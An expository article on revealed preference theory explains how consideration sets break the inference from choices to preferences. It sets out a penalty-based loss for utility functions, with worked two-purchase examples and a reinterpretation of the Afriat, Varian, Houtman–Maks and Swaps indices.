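# Consideration sets and inferred preferences: penalising the options a decision-maker is assumed to have overlooked

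## Why a choice may not reveal a preference

Economists use revealed preference to learn what people want from what they choose. If a person takes one thing when another was on offer for the same money or less, the economist concludes that the person likes the chosen thing at least as well. Paul Samuelson set out the idea in 1938, and much of the theory of consumer demand now rests on it. The inference assumes that the person compared the two things. But a shopper in front of thirty shampoos may weigh up four of them and never look at the rest. Marketing researchers and economists call those four the shopper's *consideration set*. The choice then shows that the shopper preferred one shampoo to three others, but gives no information about the remaining twenty-six. Theorists therefore have to work out how much an observer can still learn about preferences when only the shopper knows what was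 in the set.

### Bundles, budgets and utility

In the standard setting, a consumer buys several goods at known prices. A *bundle* lists the quantity of each good, so (5, 2) means five units of the first good and two of the second. Its cost is the sum of price times quantity over all the goods, written p · q for prices p and bundle q. When the consumer buys q at prices p, the *budget set* is every bundle that costs no more than q at those prices. The observer does not need to know the consumer's income, because actual spending sets the limit.

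A *utility function* U gives each bundle a number, with higher numbers for bundles the consumer likes better. It *rationalises* a set of purchases if each purchased bundle scores at least as high as everything else in its budget set. If the consumer buys bundle qₜ at prices pₜ, for t = 1, …, T, this means that U(qₜ) ≥ U(q) whenever pₜ · q ≤ pₜ · qₜ.

This requirement by itself rules out no purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that a constant function, which gives every bundle the same number, meets it whatever the consumer buys, because a consumer who is indifferent among all bundles might buy any of them. Economists therefore usually ask for a *well-behaved* utility function, one that is continuous and gives a higher value when there is more of some good and no less of any other.

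Even that modest condition makes some purchases impossible to explain. For example, a shopper might buy two goods on two days and spend 12 each day.

| | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | (2, 1) | A = (5, 2) | 12 | 10.5 for B |
| Day 2 | (1, 2) | B = (3, 4.5) | 12 | 9 for A |

On day 1 the shopper could have bought B and had 1.5 left, exactly enough for another half unit of each good, so the bundle (3.5, 5) was also affordable. Under a well-behaved utility function, (3.5, 5) has higher utility than B. The shopper chose A instead, so A must have at least as much utility as (3.5, 5), which means U(A) > U(B). On day 2 the shopper could have bought A and had 3 left, enough for one more unit of each good. B must therefore have at least as much utility as (6, 3), which has higher utility than A, so U(B) > U(A). No function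 satisfies both inequalities.

### GARP and Afriat's theorem

The general version of this argument needs two relations between bundles. A bundle qₜ bought at prices pₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to q, written qₜ R q, if q cost no more than qₜ at those prices (pₜ · qₜ ≥ pₜ · q). If q cost strictly less (pₜ · qₜ > pₜ · q), the preference is strict, written qₜ P q. Any well-behaved utility function that rationalises the purchases gives qₜ at least as high a score as q when qₜ R q, and a higher score when qₜ P q.

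The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out any chain of purchases in which q₁ R q₂ R … R qₖ and also qₖ P q₁, because such a chain would imply that U(q₁) > U(q₁). The shopper's two purchases violate GARP with the shortest possible chain, A P B and B P A. When there are only two goods, any violation includes a pair of purchases like this one, but with more goods the observer also has to check longer chains.

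In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a well-behaved utility function rationalises a finite set of purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP. The "only if" part is easy to see, but the "if" part is surprising. *Afriat's theorem* implies that the absence of circles is the theory's only testable implication for such purchases.

The proof works through a system of inequalities. GARP holds exactly when there is a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

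uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (qₛ − qₜ).

One can read uₜ as the utility of purchase t and λₜ as the utility of a little extra money on that occasion. The shopper's inequalities are u_B ≤ u_A − 1.5λ₁ and u_A ≤ u_B − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −1.5λ₁ − 3λ₂, which is false whenever λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

Suppose the shopper had instead bought (2, 8) on day 1. That also costs 12, but it would have cost 18 on day 2, so the purchase of B no longer implies anything about it. The inequalities now have a solution, for example u = 2 for (2, 8), u = 0 for B, and both λs equal to 1. Afriat's construction turns the solution into a utility function by taking, for each bundle, the lowest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (q − qₜ). Here that gives

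U(x, y) = min(2x + y − 10, x + 2y − 12).

The function explains both purchases because (2, 8) scores 2, the highest of any bundle the shopper could afford on day 1, and B scores 0, the highest on day 2. Checking whether such numbers exist is a linear programming problem, so the test takes little computation even on long purchase records.

Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* that field and laboratory data commonly violate GARP. But a violation doesn't always mean that someone chose badly. The inference that a strictly cheaper bundle is strictly worse assumed that the leftover money could buy a little more of everything, which may be impossible when goods come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of someone who buys one unit of good 1 at prices (3, 2) and one unit of good 2 at prices (2, 3). These purchases violate GARP, yet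 a person who cares only about the total number of units could make both, since the money buys at most one unit each time. The problem disappears if the person could have spent the change on at least one divisible good, even an unobserved one. The shopper's goods are divisible (B contains 4.5 units of one of them), so this explanation doesn't apply to A and B.

### What the inference takes for granted

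The shopper's tastes may have changed overnight, and one branch of the literature treats utility as random. Alternatively, we can keep a single fixed utility function and question whether the shopper actually compared A with B.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, separate three assumptions that the standard approach combines: that the decision-maker correctly identifies the available options, chooses as if maximising some ranking of them, and actually likes them in that order. To show how the inference can fail, they describe a person who receives the files of two candidates in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading either. An observer would conclude that the person prefers candidate A to candidate B, but the person simply likes to take whichever file is on top.

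Consideration-set models drop only the assumption that a person considers every available option. The person still has a stable ranking and picks the best option, but from a shorter list. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and takes the best item there. If the person's favourite item is on page two, an observer who assumes they considered every result will wrongly infer that they prefer the item they chose.

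Such mistakes can distort estimates of demand as well as rankings. *Empirical Search and Consideration Sets* (Honka, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2019) describes a buyer who pays $5 for a product when a shop nearby sells the same product for $4. A simple explanation is that the buyer did not know about the other shop, but an analyst who assumes full information might conclude instead that the buyer hardly cares about price, or even that demand rises with price.

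In a laboratory, researchers can know the best option in advance and count how often subjects miss it. Dean (2022), in *Bounded Rationality I*, reports an experiment in which 22 subjects chose among sums written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and earned the value of the sum they picked. Everyone prefers more money, so any choice below the maximum was a mistake. With ten options and three operations in each sum, subjects missed the best option 7% of the time. With forty options and seven operations, they missed it 65% of the time, and the average loss rose from $0.41 to $7.12. Some of these mistakes were presumably arithmetic errors on options the subjects did look at, so the failure rate does not measure limited consideration alone. But it rose with the number of options at both levels of difficulty, as one would expect if people stop looking before the end of a long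 list.

### From marketing to economics

Marketing researchers took up the idea long before economic theorists did. *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) traces it to the "evoked set", a concept Howard and Sheth introduced in 1969. The practical motive was forecasting. According to *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009), companies in the early 1970s tried out most new products in test markets that often cost one to two million dollars. Researchers developed a cheaper substitute, using simulated stores and statistical models of choice, and soon found that the average consumer did not consider every brand. In a market with 32 deodorants, for instance, the average consumer considered about four. Accurate forecasts of market share required a model of choice within each person's consideration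 set and a separate model of how a new product gets into it.

Later measurements gave similar numbers. Hauser and Wernerfelt list 23 product categories from a database of such forecasting exercises, with average consideration sets ranging from 2.2 brands for air freshener to 6.9 for beer. They also cite a 1978 calculation by Hauser, in which knowing which brands each person considered accounted for 78% of the predictable part of consumers' choices. A model of preferences among those brands added the other 22%.

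Researchers have defined the consideration set in several ways, and some of the older published sizes are really counts of the brands a household bought over a year or two. The 78% does not measure oversight. The calculation credits the consideration set before preferences, and people leave some brands out because they dislike them. The figure does mean that a forecaster who ignores the narrowing of options loses most of the available information.

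Economists had a separate reason to expect people to narrow their options, since George Stigler had argued in 1961 that looking for a better price takes time and effort. Honka and colleagues credit Hauser and Wernerfelt, together with Roberts and Lattin in 1991, with starting the work on statistical models that include consideration in consumer choice. Records of online browsing have since let researchers observe part of the process. Dean describes work by De los Santos and colleagues, who used the browsing records of 152,000 people and divided the online book trade into four sellers. Buyers visited fewer than four sellers on average, and in 37% of cases they did not buy from the cheapest.

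Work on consideration sets in revealed preference theory came later. Masatlioglu and colleagues worked out what can be inferred from choices from finite menus when attention is limited. Demuynck and Seel (2018), in *Revealed Preference with Limited Consideration*, derived tests for consumers who use consideration sets to simplify their spending decisions. In most of this work, the analyst observes only prices and purchases, or menus and choices, and has to infer the rest, including the consideration set.

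### Any preference can explain any choice

Chen and colleagues define the consideration set at purchase t as a set Cₜ that contains the purchased bundle qₜ and lies inside the budget set. A utility function U and a list of consideration sets, one for each purchase, rationalise the data if, at every purchase t, U(qₜ) ≥ U(q) for every q in Cₜ. If every Cₜ is the full budget set, this is the standard theory.

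If the consideration sets are unrestricted, each one could contain just the bundle that the consumer bought, so that Cₜ = {qₜ}. The condition then becomes U(qₜ) ≥ U(qₜ), which is true for any utility function U. Every utility function therefore explains every possible set of purchases, a point that Masatlioglu and colleagues credit to Hausman.

This problem is worse than the one created by the constant utility function. Assuming that more is better was enough to restore the theory's content in that case, but the argument here works equally well for well-behaved utility functions. Collecting more purchases does not help, because the same argument applies to each new one. No data could contradict the model or favour one preference ranking over another, so we can neither test the model nor use it to infer preferences.

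Suppose the shopper's utility is 2x + y, which gives A a score of 12 and B a score of 10.5. No affordable bundle on day 1 scores above 12, so buying A was sensible even if the shopper considered every option. On day 2 the shopper bought B but could have scored 24 by spending everything on the first good, and so must have overlooked that bundle and many others, including A. Now suppose the utility is x + 2y, which gives A a score of 9 and B a score of 12. Then buying B was sensible, and the shopper overlooked better bundles only on day 1. The two functions rank A and B in opposite orders, yet both fit the data perfectly if consideration sets are unrestricted.

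If the shopper has a single well-behaved utility function, the GARP violation still proves that the consideration set was smaller than the budget set on at least one of the days. If A is at least as good as B, then (6, 3) is better than both, and the shopper must have missed it on day 2. If B is at least as good as A, the shopper must have missed (3.5, 5) on day 1. We can't tell from the data which day it was, and we would need to know that to rank A and B.

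Consideration sets with a single member do occur. *Consideration sets of size one* (Laurent, Lapersonne and Le Goff, 1995) studied about a thousand recent buyers of new cars and found that 17% had considered only the brand of their previous car, though they may have compared several of its models. These buyers were a minority, and the marketing figures put the typical set at several brands. An explanation in which the shopper considered only one bundle every time is therefore possible but usually far-fetched. To learn anything from the shopper's choices, an analyst needs a principled way to penalise such an explanation for being far-fetched.

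There are three main ways of doing so, and they need different kinds of data. Chen and colleagues allow small consideration sets but penalise them, with a penalty that never falls as the sets shrink. They judge each utility function by the smallest penalty under which it explains the purchases. This method works on a short list of purchases like the shopper's. Masatlioglu and colleagues restrict how the sets may form. Their rule, the *attention filter*, says that removing an option the person was not considering does not change the consideration set. Inferring preferences under this rule relies on comparing choices across overlapping menus. The third approach treats consideration as random and estimates how likely each option is to enter the set. It requires data on how often people choose each option and how those frequencies change when menus or prices change.

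## From consideration sets to a loss function on utility functions

The February 2026 version of *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* turns penalising small consideration sets into a general method for scoring utility functions. The analyst decides which consideration sets are possible and how heavily to penalise small ones, and these decisions determine a score, the *loss*, for every utility function. The loss is zero if the function explains every purchase without assuming that the decision-maker overlooked any options. A higher loss means that the analyst must assume the decision-maker overlooked more to make the function fit.

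### Lists of consideration sets

The data D are the prices and the bundle bought on each of T occasions, and Fₜ is the full budget set on occasion t. The analyst can't observe what the consumer considered, so works with hypothetical lists C = (C₁, …, C_T) of consideration sets, one for each occasion. The list F = (F₁, …, F_T) describes a consumer who compared every affordable bundle every time.

A *model* is a rule that determines which lists are possible for given data. The only requirement is that every model allow F, so that full rationality is always a candidate explanation. The most permissive model allows every list. A stricter one might require at least two bundles in each set. Because a model applies to whole lists, it can also link occasions, for example by assuming that the consumer is equally careless every time. The attention filter of Masatlioglu and colleagues also links occasions,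 so an analyst could adopt it as the model and still penalise small sets.

One list is *richer* than another if each of its sets contains the corresponding set in the other list. A utility function that explains the data with a richer list also explains them with a less rich one, because a bundle that beats every alternative in a set also beats every alternative in any subset. Many pairs of lists are not comparable. For example, if the consumer overlooks something only on day 1 in one list and only on day 2 in another, neither list is richer.

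### The penalty and its two conditions

A *penalty function* κ gives each possible list a number κ(C; D) that is zero or higher. It must meet two conditions:

- κ(F; D) = 0, so full consideration carries no penalty.
- If C is richer than C′, then κ(C; D) ≤ κ(C′; D), so shrinking the sets never lowers the penalty.

Under the zero condition, a utility function that explains the purchases in the standard way receives no penalty. The monotonicity condition works against the advantage that small sets would otherwise have, because shrinking the sets to rescue a utility function may raise its penalty.

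These conditions allow almost any measure of size. With two goods, the analyst could add up the area of the bundles the consumer overlooked, or count the occasions on which the consumer overlooked anything. The penalty can depend on the data, so the analyst could also divide each area by the area of that day's budget set, to stop days with high spending from dominating the total. Monotonicity ranks only lists that are nested inside one another, so it does not determine whether one large oversight is worse than two small ones, or whether an oversight should count for less on a day with high spending. The long-established Afriat, Varian, Swaps and Houtman–Maks indices each correspond to a particular choice of model and penalty.

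### The loss and the index

To score a utility function U, the analyst takes all the possible lists with which U explains the data and finds the lowest penalty among them:

Q(U; D) = inf { κ(C; D) : C is a possible list, and U and C together rationalise D }.

Here "inf" stands for infimum, which is the smallest penalty if there is one, and otherwise the value that the penalties approach from above without reaching. If U explains the data under full consideration, then F is among the lists that work and its penalty is zero, so the loss is zero. Any loss function must have this property, and the zero condition guarantees it here.

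In the permissive model, the loss for U is the penalty on the richest list that works with U, which leaves out only the affordable bundles that U scores above the purchase. Every list that works with U must leave out these bundles, so by monotonicity none has a lower penalty, and the analyst doesn't have to search for the best list. A stricter model may not allow this list. For instance, if the consumer must be equally careless every day, the analyst may have to assume oversights on a day when U explains the purchase without them. If no allowed list works with U, the loss is usually defined as infinite.

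The *goodness-of-fit index* then takes the lowest loss over all the utility functions under consideration, here the well-behaved ones:

τ(D) = inf { Q(U; D) : U is well-behaved }.

The loss compares utility functions on the same data. The index describes the data, and an analyst can use it to compare consumers.

### When a loss of zero means a perfect explanation

A penalty of zero for every list satisfies both conditions, because full consideration has a penalty of zero and shrinking a set never lowers the penalty. But in the permissive model, one-bundle consideration sets make every utility function fit the data, so every function has a loss of zero, every data set has an index of zero, and the analyst learns nothing. In a stricter model, a zero penalty still separates the functions that fit the data with some allowed list from those that fit with none, though all of this information comes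 from the model's restrictions.

A loss function is *accurate* if the loss is zero only when the utility function explains the data under full consideration. The two conditions on the penalty do not ensure this, because they do not guarantee that the oversights that matter carry a positive penalty.

Suppose that a continuous utility function U fails to explain a purchase. Some affordable bundle then has higher utility than the one the consumer bought. By continuity, so does a slightly cheaper bundle, and so do all the bundles close enough to it. If U is the consumer's utility function, the consumer must have overlooked a whole region of the budget set, with a positive area (or volume, if there are more than two goods). In the permissive model, the loss is therefore accurate if the penalty is positive whenever a consideration set leaves out a region of positive area. The penalty for missing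 a single isolated bundle could be zero, since missing that bundle alone can never account for a purchase that a continuous utility function fails to explain.

Stricter models need a further condition on the penalty, because the loss is an infimum. A model might allow a sequence of lists that all work with U and have penalties of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the loss is zero even though every penalty is positive. To rule this out, for each region of positive area, the analyst needs a positive lower bound on the penalties of lists that leave it out. Total overlooked area meets this condition, because a list that leaves out a region has a penalty at least as large as the region's area.

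### Two utility functions for the same shopper

The shopper with two purchases bought A = (5, 2) on day 1, at prices (2, 1), and B = (3, 4.5) on day 2, at prices (1, 2). Each day's budget set is a triangle with an area of 36. We can again compare the functions 2x + y and x + 2y, using the permissive model.

Under the utility function 2x + y, only the purchase of B has to be explained by overlooked bundles. The bundles that the shopper must have overlooked on day 2 fill a triangle with corners at B, (5.25, 0) and (12, 0), which has an area of 15.19.

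Under the utility function x + 2y, only the purchase of A has to be explained by assuming that the decision-maker overlooked better bundles they could afford. On day 1, these bundles fill a triangle with corners at A, (0, 4.5) and (0, 12), which has an area of 18.75.

| | 2x + y | x + 2y |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A above B | B above A |
| Bundles the shopper must have overlooked | Day 2: affordable, with 2x + y above 10.5 | Day 1: affordable, with x + 2y above 9 |
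| Loss if the penalty is total overlooked area | 15.19 | 18.75 |
| Loss if the penalty is the number of days with an oversight | 1 | 1 |
| Loss if overlooked area on day 1 counts half | 15.19 | 9.38 |

All three penalties meet both conditions, but they rank the utility functions differently. Under one, 2x + y fits better; under another, the two functions tie; and under the third, x + 2y fits better. The conditions don't determine the ranking because one function needs a smaller set on day 2 and the other needs a smaller set on day 1. The analyst has to decide how to trade off oversights on different days. Outside evidence, such as a record that the shop was unusually crowded on day 1, might justify a particular trade-off, but the purchases don't.

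These are also only two of infinitely many utility functions. Others that rank B above A may require the analyst to assume much less oversight than x + 2y does. To find the least oversight that any well-behaved function requires, the analyst has to work from the consideration sets instead.

### Testing a given list

To check whether any well-behaved utility function explains the purchases, given a proposed list of consideration sets, the analyst can use a theorem that Nishimura, Ok and Quah proved in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (2016). It is more general than Afriat's theorem, which applies only to budget sets, and covers any finite number of *compact* choice sets. A set of bundles is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges. Every finite set of bundles is compact, and so is every budget set.

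The test redefines the two relations used in GARP. The relation qₜ R qₛ holds if Cₜ contains a bundle with at least as much of every good as qₛ, and qₜ P qₛ holds if such a bundle also has more of some good. The consumer therefore chose qₜ while considering something at least as good as qₛ under R, and something better under P. The data satisfy *cyclical consistency* if there is no chain q₁ R q₂ R … R qₖ in which qₖ P q₁. The theorem states that a well-behaved utility function explains the purchases, given the consideration sets, if and only if cyclical consistency holds. When every consideration set is the full budget set, this condition is the same as GARP.

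An earlier extension by Forges and Minelli (2009) required each set to contain every bundle smaller than its members. Consideration sets rarely have that property, since someone can consider buying five apples and two pears without considering four apples and two pears. Nishimura and colleagues do not impose this requirement.

They also describe how to run the test:

1. Check that no consideration set contains a bundle with more of some good, and no less of any other, than the bundle bought from it.
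2. For each pair of purchases, check whether R or P holds between them.
3. Use a standard algorithm to find every cycle.
4. Reject the list if any cycle contains a P.

With T different purchased bundles, step 2 needs at most T(T − 1) comparisons, so the test is quick if it is easy to check whether a consideration set contains a bundle at least as large as a given one. Unlike Afriat's proof, which constructs a utility function, this proof only shows that one exists.

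Suppose the shopper considered only A and B on both days. Then A R B and B R A, but P holds in neither direction, because neither bundle has at least as much of both goods as the other. The list passes the test, and indifference between A and B explains the choices. Now add (3.5, 5) to the day-1 set. This bundle has more of both goods than B, so A P B. Together with B R A, this violates cyclical consistency, so the list fails the test and no well-behaved function can explain the choices.

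The theorem also applies to lotteries with money prizes if the analyst replaces "more of some good" with *first-order stochastic dominance*. One lottery dominates another in this sense if, for every sum, its chance of paying that much or more is at least as high, and for some sum it is higher. An analyst could therefore test proposed consideration sets the same way in experiments on risky choices.

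### The least oversight that explains the purchases

In the permissive model, the analyst can also compute the index by looking for the lowest penalty among compact lists that pass the test, without searching through utility functions. For the shopper, this means breaking the cycle between A and B with the smallest penalty, where the penalty is the total overlooked area.

We first consider the functions that rank B at least as high as A. On day 1, the shopper could afford B with 1.5 left over. Under these functions, every affordable bundle with more of one good than B and no less of the other is better than B, and so better than A. The shopper must have overlooked all of these bundles, which fill a triangle with corners at B, (3.75, 4.5) and (3, 6) and an area of 0.5625. Each of these functions therefore has a loss of at least 0.5625.

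Some functions come arbitrarily close to this figure. Suppose that on day 1 the shopper overlooked every affordable bundle with more than 2.9 units of the first good and more than 4.4 of the second, and considered everything else. On day 2 the shopper considered the whole budget set. The day-1 set is compact and contains nothing with at least as much of both goods as B, so A R B does not hold and there is no cycle. The theorem then guarantees a well-behaved utility function that explains both purchases. It must rank B above A, because on day 2 the shopper bought B after considering (6, 3). The overlooked area is 0.81, and it approaches 0.5625 as the cut-offs approach 3 and 4.5.

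The cut-offs can't be exactly 3 and 4.5. On day 1 the shopper would then have considered (3, 5), which has as much of the first good as B and more of the second, so A P B would hold again. Leaving out (3, 5) and the other bundles on that edge doesn't help, because the shopper would still have considered bundles just to the left of the edge. A continuous function that scores those bundles no higher than A can't score (3, 5) above A. The analyst can approach the lowest loss but not reach it, a common problem with these measures.

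If instead the function ranks A at least as high as B, the shopper must have overlooked bundles on day 2. At that day's prices, A cost 3 less than the budget. The affordable bundles with more of one good than A and at least as much of the other fill a triangle of area 2.25, with corners at A, (8, 2) and (5, 3.5).

The index is therefore 0.5625, about 1.6% of one day's budget set, and every well-behaved function with a loss below 2.25 ranks B above A. Of the two linear functions, however, the one that ranked A above B had the lower loss. Most of the linear functions' loss came from bundles far from A and B, which the shopper would have had to overlook only because the functions are linear. An analyst who wants to know how the shopper ranks A and B should not rely on comparing one function from each ranking.

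The conclusion still depends on the penalty. If the analyst weighted overlooked area on day 2 less than a quarter as heavily as on day 1, minimising oversight would favour A. But that weighting is fairly extreme, and most analysts would need a specific reason to adopt it.

### Convex preferences need more oversight

Economists often assume that preferences are *convex*, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two. With ordinary budget sets, this assumption doesn't make the test any stricter, because purchases that satisfy GARP always fit some convex preference. Quah and Tang (2026) explain in *Revealed Convex Preference* that with choice sets of other shapes, choices have to pass a strictly harder test to fit a convex preference than to fit one that need not be convex.

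The day-1 set with cut-offs at 2.9 and 4.4 is an example. If B is better than A and preferences are convex, the bundle halfway between them, (4, 3.25), is at least as good as A. The bundle (4.2, 3.5) has more of both goods than this mixture, so it is strictly better than A. It cost 11.9 on day 1 and lies outside the region the shopper supposedly overlooked, so the shopper should have bought it instead of A. No convex preference therefore fits the list, even though it passes the test for well-behaved functions.

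With convex preferences, the shopper must also have overlooked the affordable bundles above the line between A and B. The smallest overlooked area rises from 0.5625 to at least 1.5 for a utility function that ranks B at least as high as A, and from 2.25 to at least 3.75 for one that ranks A at least as high as B. The index therefore depends on which utility functions the analyst permits, as well as on the model and penalty.

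Quah and Tang give a test for convex preferences with such choice sets, though the resulting utility function may not be continuous. They also prove that the simpler cycle test is enough when the bundles outside each choice set form a convex set. Budget sets have this property but usually lose it when a piece is missing from the middle.

### How far to invoke bounded rationality

*Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* describes the loss as the smallest departure from full rationality, measured by the penalty, that lets a given utility function explain the data. When purchases violate GARP, anyone who still believes in a single well-behaved utility function has to assume some bounded rationality, and the loss measures how much each candidate function requires. They can still say that the shopper considered only one bundle each time, but this no longer makes all utility functions equally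 good explanations.

The loss is a minimum, though, and the shopper may have overlooked far more. If the model allows the sets that the shopper really considered, their penalty is at least the loss of the shopper's true utility function, and the index can be lower than that loss. An index of 1.6% of a budget set isn't evidence that the shopper compared the other 98%. The marketing studies found that people typically consider a handful of brands.

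This gap can also lead the analyst to the wrong ranking. Suppose the shopper's true utility is 2x + y, and on day 2 the shopper considered only B and a few worse bundles. The purchases would be the same, and the area penalty would still favour functions that rank B above A. The method assumes that explanations in which the shopper overlooks less are more credible. This is reasonable when the analyst knows nothing about how the shopper searched, but less so where large oversights are normal. A small consideration set is also not always a failure of rationality, since the shopper may prefer to spend time on something other than comparing options.

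Limited consideration is only one way to explain choices that a single utility function can't. According to the same paper, an online appendix extends the approach to other models of bounded rationality, such as two-stage choice. In two-stage models, a person typically uses one criterion to narrow down the options and another to choose among those that remain.

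## Established measures of irrationality as penalties on consideration sets

Economists usually score violations of GARP with the Afriat, Varian, Houtman–Maks or Swaps index. The inventors of these indices were thinking mainly about wasted money, margins of error, stray purchases and lost welfare, but Chen and colleagues prove that Afriat's measure also results from a particular model of consideration sets and a particular penalty. They add in a footnote that the other three measures do too, and leave the derivations to the reader. The derivations are short and show which oversights each measure penalises heavily.

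### Shrinking the budget

In 1973 Afriat proposed that a purchase should reveal a preference only over bundles that cost clearly less, at most some share e of what the consumer spent. A utility function U *e-rationalises* the purchases if, on every occasion t,

U(qₜ) ≥ U(q) whenever pₜ · q ≤ e pₜ · qₜ.

When e is 1, this is ordinary rationalisation. When e is 0, the purchase only has to beat an empty basket, so every well-behaved function passes. The Afriat loss is the smallest cut in the budgets that lets U pass:

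A(U; D) = 1 − sup { e : U e-rationalises D }.

"Sup" stands for supremum, the upper counterpart of the infimum. Suppose the shopper's utility is x + 2y. Then A = (5, 2) and (0, 4.5) both score 9, but (0, 4.5) cost only 4.5 on day 1. The day-1 budget has to shrink from 12 to 4.5 to exclude every bundle better than A, so the loss is 1 − 4.5/12 = 0.625.

To express this as a penalty, Chen and colleagues allow one list of consideration sets for each value of e. On every occasion, the consumer considers the bundle bought and everything that costs at most the share e of spending:

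Cₜ = {qₜ} ∪ { q : pₜ · q ≤ e pₜ · qₜ }.

The penalty is 1 − e. It is zero when the consumer considers the full budget sets and rises as e falls and the sets shrink, so it meets both conditions on a penalty. U explains the purchases with one of these lists exactly when U e-rationalises them, so the lowest penalty is the Afriat loss.

The analyst can compute the index without searching through utility functions. She counts qₜ as revealed preferred to q only if q cost at most e times as much as qₜ, and looks for the highest e at which the cycles disappear. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, describes a search that halves the interval each time, so n tests locate e to within 1/2ⁿ. Chen and colleagues also give an exact method, which is possible because the answer must be one of the ratios of one bundle's cost to another's. For the shopper, these ratios are 10.5/12 = 0.875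 on day 1 and 9/12 = 0.75 on day 2. The cycle remains at e = 0.875 and disappears just below it, so the Afriat index is 0.125. Applied papers usually report e itself, here 0.875, and call it the *critical cost efficiency index*.

Varian wanted a measure of whether a departure from maximisation matters economically. Nobody expects consumers to maximise utility exactly, he argued, so with enough data a statistical test will always reject the theory, even for people who come very close. He gave each purchase its own share eₜ and described 1 − eₜ as a margin of error. For a given utility function, the highest possible eₜ is the least money that would have bought an equally good bundle that day, divided by what the consumer spent. The Varian loss combines the shares into one number:

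V(U; D) = inf { f(e₁, …, e_T) : U passes with the shares e₁, …, e_T }.

The function f is zero only when every share is 1, and it falls when any share rises. Varian's example was the sum of the squared shortfalls (1 − eₜ)², and the plain sum of the shortfalls is also common. The consideration sets are Afriat's, except that each occasion has its own eₜ. The penalty is f. Both conditions hold for the same reasons as before. If f is the largest shortfall, the result is Afriat's loss.

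### Discarding purchases

Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, represented purchases as a network. Each purchase is a point, an arrow runs from one point to another when the purchases reveal a preference between them, and violations appear as loops. Their algorithm finds the minimal groups of points whose removal leaves no loop. They used the strong axiom of revealed preference, which is slightly stricter than GARP because it also rules out indifference between different bundles in a cycle. Researchers now use the idea with either axiom. Some, such as Heufer and Hjertstrand, report how many purchases remain in the largest consistent subset, and others report how many they had to discard.

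The Houtman–Maks loss of U is the number of purchases that U fails to explain. In the corresponding model, the consumer considers either the full budget set or only the bundle bought, and the penalty is the number of occasions with a one-bundle set. Any utility function explains a choice from a single bundle, so assigning a one-bundle set to a purchase has the same effect as discarding that purchase. Richer lists contain fewer one-bundle sets, so their penalty is never higher.

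### Counting better options

The Swaps index was the closest of these measures to consideration sets in its original form. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester start with choices from finite menus. For a given ranking, they count the options in each menu that rank above the chosen one, which they describe as options the person ignored. These options would have to swap places with the chosen one to make it the best on the menu. They weight each count by how often that menu and choice are observed, add up the weighted counts and look for the ranking with the lowest total.

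A budget set contains infinitely many bundles, so Chen and colleagues replace the count with a volume, or an area when there are two goods:

S(U; D) = Σₜ volume { q in Fₜ : U(q) > U(qₜ) }.

Consideration sets can be any sets with a well-defined volume, and the penalty is the total volume they leave out. The largest consideration sets consistent with U leave out exactly the bundles counted in this formula, so the lowest penalty is S(U; D). For two goods, this is the familiar total overlooked area.

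| Measure | Consideration sets allowed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | The bundle bought, plus everything costing at most a common share e of spending | 1 − e |
| Varian | The same, with a separate share eₜ on each occasion | f(e₁, …, e_T) |
| Houtman–Maks | The full budget set or the bundle bought alone | Number of one-bundle sets |
| Swaps | Any set with a well-defined volume | Total volume left out |

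### The shopper's scores

Chen and colleagues prove that the Afriat, Varian and Swaps indices depend only on how a utility function ranks the bundles bought, so the analyst can go through these rankings one by one. If the shopper ranks B above A, the day-1 share must fall to 0.875, because B cost that fraction of the day-1 budget, and the day-2 share can stay at 1. If the shopper ranks A above B, the day-2 share must fall to 0.75. A tie would require both cuts, so it never gives a lower score.

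| Measure | Lowest loss with B above A | Lowest loss with A above B | Index | Index if the shopper makes both purchases twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Varian, summed shortfalls | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Houtman–Maks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Swaps | 0.5625 | 2.25 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |

Three of the measures favour B over A. Houtman–Maks gives no reason to prefer either ranking, since discarding either purchase breaks the cycle.

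The last column shows how Afriat's index differs from Varian's. Afriat's index depends only on the worst occasion, so someone who repeats the shopper's mistake every week for a year gets the same score as someone who makes it once. The other three measures add up the repetitions. In practice, though, the two budget-based indices tend to agree. Among the 267 households whose drinks purchases Chen and colleagues studied, the rank correlation was 0.92 between Afriat and Varian but 0.44 between Afriat and Houtman–Maks.

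The Swaps and Afriat numbers are related in a simple way. On day 1 the shopper could have bought B and kept 12.5% of the budget. The affordable bundles with at least as much of both goods as B form a copy of the budget triangle at 12.5% of its scale, so they fill 0.125², or 1.6%, of its area. With three goods, the same 12.5% would give 0.2% of the volume, and with ten goods about a billionth. Swaps scores are therefore not comparable between data sets with different numbers of goods, even as shares of the budget set.

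### Which oversights count as serious

Some of these consideration sets would be strange descriptions of a real shopper. Under Afriat's, the shopper compares every cheap bundle and misses all the expensive ones except the one in the basket, although people with 12 to spend presumably look mostly at bundles that cost about 12. But an analyst can use the measures without believing in these shapes, because all four losses also arise in the permissive model, where any list is possible. Only the penalties need to change:

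- For Afriat, find the cheapest overlooked bundle on each occasion and work out what share of spending it would have saved. The penalty is the largest of these shares.
- For Varian, combine the same shares using f.
- For Houtman–Maks, count the occasions on which the consumer overlooked anything at all.
- For Swaps, add up the overlooked volume, as before.

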